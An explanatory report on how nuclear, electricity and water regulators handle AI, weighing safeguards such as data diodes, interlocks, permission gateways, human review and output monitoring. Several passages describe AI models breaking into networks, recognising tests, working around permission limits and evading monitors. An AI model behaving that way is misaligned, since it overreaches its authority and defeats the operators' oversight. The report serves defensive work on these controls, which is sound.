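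Frontier AI may lose the exemption sooner than older software because developers replace its models so often. That depends largely on whether authorities count a new model inside an existing assistant as a significant change. If they do, suppliers will have a reason to keep an old model even when a newer one is safer. Otherwise, a product could keep the exemption while behaving quite differently from the version that qualified for it.

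### Why the scope is narrow and the start is late

The EU says it kept the scope narrow so that heavy duties fall only on systems that pose a significant risk. According to the July amendment, the old definition of a safety component was unclear and risked classifying systems as high-risk without good reason.

There is a practical case for this too. If every forecasting or maintenance tool needed a full technical file, utilities might put off useful ones while their engineers wrote documents. For a demand forecast that other safety systems back up, the argument is convincing. It is weaker for an assistant that advises control room staff, because the danger there depends on whether people still check the advice, and a supplier's statement of purpose cannot settle that. (The Commission can add uses to Annex III later.)

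High-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus delayed them by 16 months. Its stated reasons are that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late, which would have made compliance much more expensive. The standards matter because a company that follows them is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

The record supports the complaint about standards. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By the time of that update, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

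The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for issuing draft guidelines, which it published in May. According to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, an official said the text needed more work to give companies legal certainty, and member states were struggling to appoint enforcers. If the requirements had taken effect on schedule, companies would have had to guess what they meant, and few authorities would have been ready to answer their questions.

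These are good reasons not to enforce the duties in 2026, but because the exemption depends on the starting date, every system that enters service during the extra 16 months can stay exempt until its design changes significantly. Under the two growth estimates from Kokotajlo and colleagues, the software tasks that AI can handle will become about 7.5 or 16 times longer over that period. The EU could have delayed the duties but kept the exemption cut-off in August 2026, which would have given suppliers more time to comply without giving them more time to sell exempt systems.

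## How do nuclear and electricity regulators treat AI?

Nuclear plants and electricity grids had specialist regulators long before governments wrote general AI laws, and those regulators are used to planning for very rare accidents. Many in industry would leave the regulation of AI to them. techUK, for example, argues that existing sector regulators are best placed to deal with AI in critical infrastructure, and that Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should not become an AI law.

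### Ranking AI by its authority

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, described five levels of AI use in its 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Level | What the AI does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, since the plant uses no AI | A conventional system shuts the reactor down when pressure passes a fixed limit |
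| 1: Insight | Assists people in ways that would not affect safety, security or control | A search tool finds an old maintenance report |
| 2: Collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety, which a person vets and carries out | An assistant recommends closing a valve |
| 3: Operation | Decides and acts while people supervise | A model adjusts coolant flow while staff watch |
| 4: Full autonomy | Runs the system without relying on people | A small remote reactor has no control room staff |

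The NRC calls these levels "notional" and says only that higher levels may need more scrutiny. The levels depend on the AI's job, not its ability, so a weak chatbot and the best model of 2026 would have the same level if they did the same work.

Level 1 requires that the AI leave decisions to people and be unable to affect safety. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts, separates these conditions, sorting AI by how much it decides alone and by how much harm its failure could do. An AI that helps engineers design a safety system has little autonomy, but an unnoticed error could be very serious, so the regulators want a robust check of its output. When an AI controls the reactor directly, people may not have time to check, so either the AI must work or a sturdier system must catch its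 failures.

The three regulators knew of no method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. They thought testing alone could not give significant assurance, because most AI systems have far too many internal states to test. Reactor staff can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when it misbehaves, which they cannot do with a neural network.

Nuclear and electricity regulators rely on the equipment around the AI, such as a conventional device that blocks unsafe commands. If no conventional system could prevent the consequences of an unsafe command, the operator may be unable to justify using AI at all.

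The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and one country's approval of an AI system does not bind the other two.

### The safety case

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) relies on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a plant is safe at each stage of its life. According to ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for its inspectors, the operator owns the case and must have an adequate one before the project moves to its next stage. The case has to cover faults as well as normal running and identify its weak points. It must also show that the operator has made the risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking every further precaution unless its cost is out of proportion to the benefit.

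A trial the regulator ran with industry shows what this involves for AI. Radiographers look for defects in X-ray images of welds, since a bad weld could leak radioactive material. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station proposed letting AI read the images first. Under the proposal, described in ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a radiographer would review every image in which the AI found a serious defect, but only a sample of those it cleared.

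The main claim in a safety case would be that no dangerous weld enters service. Part of the evidence would be a test showing, with 95% confidence, that the AI detects at least 90% of defective welds, which is the industry standard. To pass, the AI would have to catch 29 defective welds out of 29, or 45 out of 46. Even 29 defective welds can be hard to collect, because careful manufacturers produce few defects.

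Even if the AI met the target, the operator would have to show that later inspections or other layers of protection make up for the defects it misses. Suppose that 20 welds in a batch of 1,000 have serious defects and the AI finds 18 of them. If the radiographer rereads 5% of the cleared images, the chance of catching at least one of the other two is only about one in ten.

A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. AI can produce convincing documents with little effort, which could make this failure more common. ONR's guide has an appendix on the lessons from the crash, and it now requires operators to disclose where they used AI to write or analyse a case.

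In the United States, a long-standing NRC rule known as 50.59 lets a plant modify its equipment without prior approval if, among other conditions, the change causes no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident or a malfunction. A plant that cannot estimate how often its AI fails would struggle to show this, so AI in a safety system would probably need the NRC's approval first.

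### What nuclear plants use now

The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reports that the Diablo Canyon plant in California uses what its owner called the first on-site generative AI at a US nuclear plant. The tool, made by the start-up Atomic Canyon, helps workers search millions of pages of technical reports and regulations.

In August 2026 Atomic Canyon and three industry bodies offered a similar assistant, NIVA, to every US commercial nuclear plant that belongs to those bodies. Constellation, which owns the country's largest nuclear fleet, already uses it (Axios, *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, 2026). NIVA answers plain-language questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, and a second assistant covers operating experience (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*).

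ONR said in April 2026 that there were still few operational uses of AI, particularly in support of safety functions. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a consultancy report that ONR commissioned, places the British industry early in the first of three phases. Operators would start with AI that has little bearing on safety, such as maintenance predictions and chat assistants. Adelard does not expect them to be able to justify critical AI systems in control rooms until the third phase, three to ten years away.

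### The review of American rules

The NRC commissioned a review of whether its own rules could cope with AI. The resulting report, published in October 2024, covered the regulations and more than 500 guides on how to comply with them. The NRC still summarised the result in November 2026 as "generally sufficient", with some areas that would benefit from clarification. (Its website now says "super intelligence" instead of AI. According to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September changed the term, which covers the same technologies.)

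The main reason for this conclusion is that most of the regulations require an action without specifying that a person must do it. Nuclear Engineering International lists exceptions. Calculations for emergency core cooling, and for whether metal will fracture, must use models based on physics, and some radiation safety work requires certified professionals.

The guides accommodated AI less well, and the reviewers found possible gaps in 71 of them. For example, many were written for periodic testing done by a technician, and the training guidance leaves unclear whether staff should still learn to operate controls that an AI normally handles.

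The NRC's staff seem to favour new guidance on AI even if the existing rules are "generally sufficient". In *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, Dennis (2025), a data scientist at the agency, reported on nine options that a staff group had considered. Leaving everything unchanged and writing new regulations were both among the four least preferred. The group preferred to write guidance, starting with areas where plants are likely to use AI soon. Dennis noted that without guidance, neither the applicant nor the NRC's reviewer can easily tell whether an application is complete. The existing rules may therefore be legally sufficient, because they allow the NRC to reject a bad application, but still give a plant little idea of what a good one contains.

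In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of its rules for licensing plants and modifying their equipment, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Chairman Ho Nieh said it would remove "unnecessary conservatism", and the agency hopes to finish it around the end of the year. The 2024 review predates the proposal, so it can't show whether the new rules will suffice.

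ONR is more positive about its own framework, which sets goals and leaves operators to decide how to meet them. According to an ONR policy paper, research the regulator commissioned in 2021 found its approach to AI "fundamentally sound" and suggested some enhancements. In ONR's view, the 2026 trial confirmed this. But the trial covered only two projects, one on welds and one on nuclear waste, and both used narrow models that learn one visual task and then stay fixed. ONR says these are easier to validate than generative AI. The trial is therefore good evidence that the framework can handle an AI that reads X-rays, but only weak evidence that it can handle a frontier model in a control room.

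### Electricity control rooms

In North America, NERC writes reliability standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Utilities must comply or risk fines. FERC can order NERC to write a new standard but cannot write one itself. A utility does not normally need either body's approval before using a new control-room tool.

An AI tool can still come under the existing standards. NERC's cybersecurity standards cover a device if its failure or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs to run reliably. An AI that opens circuit breakers clearly qualifies, but an assistant that sorts alarms is a harder case. If it hid an important alarm, staff could lose the minutes they needed to respond, but the utility might argue that its staff, not the assistant, control the grid.

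For covered systems at the more important sites, the utility must restrict suppliers' remote access, keep a record of the installed software and authorise changes to it. After a change, it must check that the security controls still work, but it does not have to check that the AI's advice is as good as before.

Other standards allow only certified staff to run the grid in real time. They also require transmission operators to assess the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes and to have a procedure for judging the quality of that analysis. The procedure would apply if an AI did the analysis.

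Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, published guidance on AI in May 2025. It recommends good practice on governance, risk and staff skills, but creates no new obligations. The binding duties come from companies' licences and from 2018 cybersecurity regulations, which require operators of essential services to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures.

More detailed advice may come from NIST, the US standards agency, which announced in April 2026 that it would write a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will probably cover safe behaviour during failures, testing alongside old control systems, and limits on AI agents. It will be voluntary, but a law firm writing on Mondaq (2026) expects it to become the practical baseline for energy companies, partly because NERC has already worked with NIST to map its cybersecurity standards to an earlier NIST framework.

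### Who has to prove what

| Regulator | What the operator must show | When | What makes the rules stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONR | Risks are as low as reasonably practicable | Before each stage, then throughout the plant's life | More possible harm, more reliance on the AI |
| NRC | The plant still meets its licence and the regulations | Before the change, with NRC approval for larger ones | Greater effect on safety |
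| NERC and FERC | The utility followed the standards | Mostly afterwards, in audits and investigations | Faster or wider effect on the grid |
| Ofgem | Its measures are appropriate and proportionate | Mostly afterwards, in inspections | Greater risk to the service |

Nuclear operators have to prove more, and earlier. This is partly because a reactor accident could be irreversible, whereas grid operators plan for the loss of any single line or generator and lose some regularly. But planning of this kind doesn't protect against the same bad advice reaching several control rooms at once. (The three nuclear regulators warn about such shared failures too, where several reactors use the same AI.)

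None of the four regimes sets a threshold for AI model capability, so they avoid the problems of the compute thresholds in AI developer laws. Capability affects the nuclear decision mainly through the evidence, since a better model may pass tests that an older one failed. The disadvantage of having no threshold is that a rise in capability does not by itself require anyone to reassess how the AI is used. An assistant can remain officially at Level 1 while staff start to treat its answers as instructions.

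### AI outside the safety system

The joint paper by the three nuclear regulators describes a hypothetical case that existing rules could easily miss. An AI studies maintenance records for the turbine, which is not part of the reactor's safety systems, and recommends skipping some maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can force the reactor to shut down, which puts extra demand on the safety systems.

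As a hypothetical example, if the shutdown system fails once in 100,000 uses and the plant needs it once a year, the chance of a failed shutdown is one in 100,000 a year. If the AI's savings on maintenance raise the number of shutdowns to four a year, the chance rises to one in 25,000 a year, even though the shutdown system is no less reliable.

A thorough safety case would include an AI tool used to save money on the turbine, because it has to cover maintenance and how faults spread. However, someone must first realise that the tool belongs in the analysis. Adelard recommends that an operator who claims an AI has no effect on safety should have to support that claim with a real argument. It also warns that an advisory AI can be high-risk if it could mislead staff during critical operations.

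AI can also affect safety through the documents it helps write. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* describes an experiment in which the US Energy Department and its partners used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, a task that usually takes a team four to six weeks. The NRC took part.

The NRC is also adopting AI for its own work. A new strategy will aim to help its reviewers find information faster and its inspectors spend less time on administration, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. If applicants and reviewers rely on similar models, both could overlook the same mistake. That makes it more important to have enough experienced reviewers who can spot a bad application, even if the rules are adequate. But the agency has been losing experienced staff.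 In May, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*. The NRC says its reviews will remain independent.

### Models that change after approval

The AI in the weld trial would stop learning after its training, and the company is developing it in-house, so the evidence would still apply to the model in use. Frontier AI, by contrast, often runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can replace it overnight.

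ONR says that updates to an AI system and gradual changes in the data it receives can invalidate earlier evidence of safety. It wants operators to have secure and traceable procedures for updates and to work out which changes require new tests. An operator can pass some of this work to its supplier by contract, but the operator remains legally accountable.

No rule states it, but in practice an operator can maintain a valid safety case that depends on a frontier model only if it can keep a particular version of that model, or at least learn of changes in advance. Otherwise, it would have to limit the model to work where a wrong answer would not affect safety, or surround it with equipment that makes any change harmless.

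The electricity standards are less clear on this point. If a utility installs new software on a covered device in its control room, it must authorise and record the change. If the device only displays text from a model on a vendor's server, the vendor can replace the model without changing anything on the device. The utility could reasonably believe it had nothing to record, even if the new model gave its staff different advice in an emergency.

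## Which security measures still work if the AI becomes more capable?

If a vendor can replace a utility's AI model overnight, the utility needs protection that works with any model. A pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose provides such protection. An engineer who checks the AI's advice protects the utility only as long as they can recognise the mistakes of the model in use. This difference is easy to miss in 2026 because some reassurances about frontier AI depend on what the models cannot yet do.

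### Safe because it is weak

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe. Part of it deals with misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developer and users did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

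Their review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

An argument that serious harm is unlikely because the model's capabilities are limited may fail with the next release, even if it was sound in July. People may also not notice when this happens. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

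Anthropic has also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned actions by one step. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible", and ten months later the company rated it low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists ways its assessment could be wrong, including abilities that change suddenly as models grow and hidden abilities stronger than the company believes.

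The reasoning above concerns catastrophic risks, but a water company could apply it too. If the company gives an AI assistant access to its control network because the current model isn't capable enough to operate a pump controller, it can rely on that reason only until the next update.

### An assistant at a waterworks

Suppose the waterworks from the earlier examples buys a language-model assistant. The assistant runs on the vendor's servers, reads the plant's chlorine, flow and alarm records, and recommends changes to the chlorine dose. The vendor hopes that the utility will eventually let the assistant adjust the pump by itself.

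The table ranks seven possible protections by how much each depends on what the model can do. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend most of them in their joint guidance, but the ranking is not theirs.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open | Dependence on the model's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way data flow | Commands from the AI to the plant | Bad advice that a person carries out, leaked data | Very low |
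| Physical interlock | Doses beyond a fixed limit | Harm within the limit | Very low |
| Conventional fallback | Loss of service when the AI goes | Errors that nobody has noticed | Low |
| Limited permissions | Actions outside a fixed list | Misuse of permitted actions, software flaws | Moderate |
| Human review | Errors that a person can spot in time | Plausible errors, hurried approvals | High |
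| Testing before use | Errors in the situations tested | Rare conditions, later versions of the model | High |
| Output monitoring | Output that looks abnormal | Harmful output that looks normal | High |

### One-way data flow

The assistant can get the plant readings it needs without a connection into the plant. Under the arrangement the agencies prefer, the plant's own network sends selected readings out to a server on the business side, and the assistant works from that copy. A staging area between the two networks logs the transfers so that staff can audit them. Neither the assistant nor an intruder who takes over the vendor's servers has a standing route back to the pump controller.

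How well this holds depends on what enforces the direction. A firewall enforces it through settings, and people get settings wrong. A data diode enforces it physically, with a light source at the plant's end of a cable and only a light detector at the other end. No hardware exists to send a signal back, so a cleverer AI gains nothing. (The server outside cannot ask for a lost reading again, so the plant may have to send each one more than once.)

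NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends building controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The advice is voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations that train or test highly capable agents. A software barrier can also be missing altogether. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces the break-ins by the company's models to a configuration mistake that had connected a supposedly closed test network to the internet.

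Even with a perfect diode, an engineer can read a bad recommendation and type it in. Data leaving the plant also creates risks. The agencies warn that network diagrams and safety logic stay valuable to attackers for years, and that a model trained on pressure or flow readings may retain traces of them. A new device with built-in AI that needs its own internet connection could open a path around the diode, so the utility has to check what it buys. The agencies suggest asking vendors whether their products can run on site and insisting that the operator can switch off the AI features.

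A diode also rules out what the vendor hoped for, since an AI that cannot send anything into the plant cannot adjust the pump.

### Physical interlocks

If the utility does let the AI control the pump, the pump's size limits the dose to 3 milligrams per litre only while the flow is normal. When the flow is low, an interlock has to limit the dose. In this interlock, a second chlorine sensor downstream feeds a relay that cuts the pump's power if the reading passes 4 milligrams per litre. The relay runs no program and has no network connection, so the AI cannot hack it, and it works without an operator whom the AI could persuade. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) cites an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which discusses the same pattern of conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

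A security measure provides little protection unless it is independent of the AI. For example, if the AI drafts the code for a pump's controller, a limit written into that code is weaker than a separate relay. But a relay that uses the same sensor as the AI will be wrong whenever that sensor is wrong.

Engineers also have to decide which state is safe. Cutting power to the chlorine pump prevents an overdose but lets water leave the plant without disinfectant. The plant therefore needs another interlock that closes the outlet when chlorine is too low, and enough treated water in its tanks to supply the town while staff find the fault.

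Designers sometimes choose the wrong safe state, especially when they borrow it from office security. Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety* (2026) reports on George Mason University research into such cases. Account lockouts, which stop people guessing passwords, shut staff out of building controls during emergencies in 2023. Encryption added delays that were too long for some safety systems, which must respond within a tenth of a second. A utility that adds strong office security to its AI could make the plant more dangerous.

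A poor AI can still do damage within the limits. It might keep the chlorine dose just above the minimum for weeks to save chemicals, leaving no margin when muddy river water uses up more of it.

### Conventional fallback

The chlorine pump's controller can set the dose without the AI assistant, using a fixed formula based on the flow, as it did before. The agencies advise operators to decide in advance when the plant should return to non-AI control, for example when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety threshold. A short conventional program could compare each dose the AI chooses with the formula's dose and remove the AI if the two differ by more than a fifth three times in a day.

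The comparison works the same way for any model, although it will also remove an AI that is right when the formula is wrong. Staff can investigate these cases without rushing, because the plant keeps running normally. The fallback cannot recall water that has already reached the taps, and it helps only after a person or an automated check has detected a problem.

### Limited permissions

The utility should give the assistant its own account, so that the logs separate its actions from employees' actions. The account might let it read records and draft work orders. If it may also adjust the pump, its commands should pass through a gateway, a small conventional program that checks each one against a list of permitted devices and ranges. The gateway does not take the AI's reasons as input, so a persuasive argument has no effect on it.

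A rule that limits single commands can fail against a series of them. If the gateway permits any change of up to 10%, seven increases in a row almost double the dose (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). A cap on the total daily change closes this gap, but someone has to think of it, and a more capable agent is better at finding gaps that nobody thought of. It could also use a harmless permission to reach a forbidden result. For example, an agent that may issue work orders but may not close a valve could send a contractor an order to close it, and the contractor may do so.

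The gateway is software, so it has flaws, and attackers or agents with better AI will find them sooner, which leaves less time to patch them. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest. According to the security company Tenable, the directive sorts flaws into 16 tiers based on factors such as how exposed a system is and whether attackers already exploit the flaw. Agencies have three days to patch flaws in the most dangerous tier and must look for signs of intrusion.

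The directive does not bind a town's waterworks, where a three-day deadline would be hard to meet because plants run continuously and need to test a patch before they install it. Help Net Security cites Advantech WebAccess, a product for supervising industrial equipment, where flawed patches opened new security holes and forced unplanned downtime. A utility that cannot patch in three days has good reason to prefer barriers that need no patches.

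The 2026 draft revision of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* adds advice on zero trust, in which a system checks every request, even one from inside its own network. This approach suits AI agents, which are inside the network by design.

### Human review

An engineer reviewing the assistant's advice compares the recommendation and its reasons with other evidence, then approves or rejects it through the plant's normal change procedure. This review should catch an obviously wrong dose. A better model will make fewer obvious errors but explain its remaining errors more fluently. The agencies encourage operators to ask AI for explanations, but call it an open question whether current tools for producing them are good enough for OT.

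When an engineer reviews an AI assistant's output, evidence from other sources matters more than the assistant's explanation. A laboratory measurement of chlorine, for example, doesn't depend on how well the assistant writes. Checking output against measurements will therefore work for several generations of models, even if reviewing the model's reasoning stops working with the next one.

Review also takes time. If each recommendation takes ten minutes to check, an engineer can check ten a day in 100 minutes. If the AI makes one decision a minute, checking them all takes 240 hours of work a day, or 30 people on eight-hour shifts. The utility would then be tempted to let the AI act while a person watches. Sharma and Pursiainen call this having a human "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where nothing happens without the person's approval. With a human on the loop, the AI's decision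 goes ahead even if the engineer is distracted, whereas with a human in the loop the pump would stay as it was.

Sharma and Pursiainen would require human approval for high-consequence decisions but consider human supervision enough for steady operation. They would let AI act without human involvement only in routine work and in tasks too fast for people, such as balancing a grid's load within milliseconds, and only with built-in safeguards.

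Thapa and colleagues propose a useful test called detection-to-containment latency, the total time from the start of unsafe behaviour until someone confirms that it is under control. Suppose a sensor at a waterworks detects an unsafe dose after 5 minutes. An engineer then needs 10 minutes to confirm the reading, 15 to reach a supervisor, and 10 to stop the pump and check the result, for a total of 40 minutes. If the water takes two hours to reach the first house, supervision is fast enough. Replacing the sensor with a more capable AI detector would save at most 5 of the 40 minutes. On an electricity grid, where failures can spread in seconds, the same procedure would be too slow.

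### Testing before use

The agencies recommend trying the AI on test equipment before using it in the plant. Testing would start with rough simulations, which allow quick trials, and move on to realistic systems with real hardware attached. At the waterworks, the assistant might first work through last year's records, then advise on a simulated plant with a real controller, and then spend a few months making live recommendations that staff don't act on. Staff would soon learn whether it makes mistakes such as confusing grams per hour with milligrams per litre.

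Testing an AI model shows operators much less about how it will handle a once-in-a-decade storm than about how it will handle ordinary conditions, and nothing certain about the vendor's next version. Testing also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as it will at work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Tests therefore give better information about a weak model that cannot tell a test from real work than about a strong model that can.

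An AI bill of materials, a supplier's list of the models, data and services inside a product, lets a utility notice that a component has changed and test the product again. Thapa and colleagues stress that such records show where a component came from but not that it is safe.

### Why most alarms are false

To monitor the AI's output, the utility logs everything the assistant receives and produces, works out the normal range of output and raises an alarm when something falls outside it. The agencies advise operators to compare the number of false alarms they expect with the number of real faults, and the false alarms can outnumber the faults.

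Suppose the AI controls a pump and a monitor checks each of its decisions. One decision in 10,000 is faulty. The monitor catches 99% of the faulty decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. In a million decisions, 100 are faulty, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good decisions. Staff therefore receive 10,098 alarms, of which only 99, about 1%, are real.

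At one check a minute, a million checks take nearly two years. Staff would see 14 or 15 alarms a day, but only about one a week would be a real fault. After a month, most people would start to dismiss the alarms quickly. If staff properly investigate only one alarm in ten, they will find about 10 of the 99 faults, which cuts the plant's detection rate from 99% to about 10%.

The table shows what would help, with each row changing one assumption.

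| Per million checks | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Monitor catches every fault | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| False alarms fall to 0.1% of good decisions | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| False alarms fall to 0.01% of good decisions | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| AI makes ten times fewer faults | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

A vendor's higher advertised detection rate helps very little here, because the false alarms cause the harm. In the last row, the AI is ten times more reliable. This is good for the town, but it also leaves the staff with 1,000 alarms for every real fault, which gives them even more reason to ignore the alarms.

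The plant could sound an alarm only when two separate monitors agree. If each is as accurate as the original and their errors are independent, about half of the alarms will be real. But two monitors that read the same dirty sensor will make the same mistake.

Monitoring thresholds don't catch harmful decisions that look ordinary, and a more capable model can produce more of them, either by accident or because it has learned what the monitor flags. Searching the logs afterwards can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth.

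### How well people supervise automation

There is more argument than measurement on how well human oversight of AI works. Sharma and Pursiainen think that constant alerts can overload control-room staff, causing them to respond late or misread what they see. They add that stress narrows people's attention in a crisis, when the AI is also most likely to face unfamiliar conditions. Thapa and colleagues count automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests, among the main ways people lose control of AI systems. Both accounts are plausible, but neither includes the share of an AI's errors that control-room engineers catch, which a regulator would want to know.

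Incidents at AI companies are weak evidence about critical infrastructure, but they give little reason for optimism. OpenAI's staff were slow to understand what their models were doing before and during the Hugging Face break-in. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in a NIST workshop warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

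A utility could test how often its staff catch wrong recommendations from the assistant. A supervisor would occasionally insert a wrong recommendation among the real ones, with a safeguard to keep it from reaching the pump, and record whether the engineer on duty noticed. Airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to baggage scans. If the utility planted one error in each of three daily shifts and staff caught every one for 100 days, it could conclude with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1% of such errors.

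The result would apply only to errors like the planted ones, which people invent, and a future model's mistakes may be much harder to see. Staff who know about the scheme may also be more alert, which is a benefit as long as the utility keeps the scheme going.

### The case for bounded use by default

Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed 226 sources on frontier AI and infrastructure security in 2026. They conclude that bounded use should be the default for high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions. Operators often cannot inspect a vendor's model or stop the service for long tests, and they may have little time to intervene, but they can decide what the model has permission to do. The review recommends read-only access, authority granted in stages, a quick way to undo changes, and separate systems for advising and acting.

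The evidence behind this is uneven. Of the 226 sources, 157 deal with new abilities to attack or defend systems, 40 with who is really in control, and only 23 with how AI failures spread from one system to another, where the review describes its evidence as comparatively sparse. Some sources count more than once. The review sorts the sources by judgment and warns against reading the result as a statistical analysis. It does not compare accident rates at plants with and without bounded use, so it cannot show how many accidents the policy would prevent.

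The review also lists the design of bounded systems among six open research problems, so it recommends as a default something that engineers do not yet fully know how to build for a working plant. The recommendation is still useful because diodes and relays need no new research. The difficult cases are agents that have real authority but whose actions must remain reversible, and a cautious operator can postpone using those.

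### NIST's planned profile

NIST's profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure may eventually turn advice like this into something an engineer can follow. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, set out the plan in a short concept note dated 7 April. NIST's *Concept Note* page, last updated the same day, invites people to join a mailing list and an online community to give feedback, but does not yet offer a draft of the profile.

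Sheh and Stanley list several strict requirements of the sector, including deterministic behaviour (the same input always produces the same output), graceful degradation (a system loses performance gradually instead of failing all at once) and fail-safe operation. Language models fit the first requirement badly because they have built-in randomness. The profile could keep them out of certain jobs or allow them where deterministic equipment has final control.

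The examples in the note could support either approach. One is a robot with redundant safety systems and a deterministic fail-safe controller, which would still protect people if a much more capable model drove the robot. Another is an AI agent that responds to cyberattacks autonomously within tested and verified guardrails. Those guardrails are only as reliable as the tests, and tests on a 2026 model provide little evidence that the guardrails will constrain its 2028 successor.

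## Can the AI be switched off without stopping the service?

Most safeguards for AI in a plant depend on being able to remove the AI. An interlock cuts the pump, an engineer overrules the assistant or the vendor withdraws the model, and the plant goes back to running as it did before. That works only while the plant still has the people and equipment to run without the AI.

A waterworks that uses an AI assistant only to search manuals can switch it off at any time. If the assistant has set the chlorine dose for five years and nobody on shift has ever dosed by hand, switching it off may force the plant to close its outlet and supply the town from its tanks. The tanks hold about a day's water, so staff would have about a day to learn to run the plant without the assistant.

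### Why an operator might keep a faulty AI running

PauseAI UK (2026), a campaign group that wants to pause frontier AI development, described the resulting incentive in evidence to a House of Commons committee. If an operator without a fallback notices its AI behaving strangely, the operator is tempted to leave it on, because switching it off would cause an outage that everyone sees, while leaving it on might turn out fine.

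Without a fallback, an operator may be strongly tempted to leave a possibly dangerous AI running. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous AI will cause 1,000 units of harm if it stays on, and that switching it off prevents all of it. Without a fallback, the outage causes 100 units of harm, so switching off makes sense only if the chance that the AI is dangerous is above 10%. With a fallback, the disruption causes 5 units of harm, so the operator should switch the AI off once that chance passes 0.5%.

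Most early warnings will fall between those two figures. If one warning in 20 is genuine, an operator with a fallback can switch off every time, losing 100 in total and avoiding the damage of 1,000. An operator without a fallback would lose 2,000 by switching off every time, so it does better to ignore all 20 warnings and suffer the damage. The same arithmetic applies to a minister who can order a shutdown.

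### Losing the skill to run the plant by hand

Ordinary staff turnover causes part of the loss of manual skill that the cyber agencies warn about. A waterworks might have 20 people who can dose chemicals by hand and need 15 of them to cover every shift. If a tenth of those remaining leave each year and their replacements learn to work only with the AI, the number falls below 15 during the third year and reaches seven after ten years. This can happen without anyone changing the written plan for manual operation or breaking a rule.

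The staff who stay also get out of practice at running the plant by hand. An operator is most likely to remove an AI when something has already gone wrong, so people who last ran the plant manually on a calm day may have to do it during a flood.

Practice is the obvious remedy. If each of five crews ran the plant without AI for one shift a year, the drills would take up five of the year's 1,095 shifts, less than half a percent. Each person would get eight hours of practice a year, which may be enough for a chlorine pump but probably not for a grid control room. A drill on a quiet weekday with managers watching is also a poor test of how a night shift would cope with two people off sick.

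### When everyone depends on the same model

A fallback at one plant often includes help from the neighbours, who cannot give it if the same model has failed them too.

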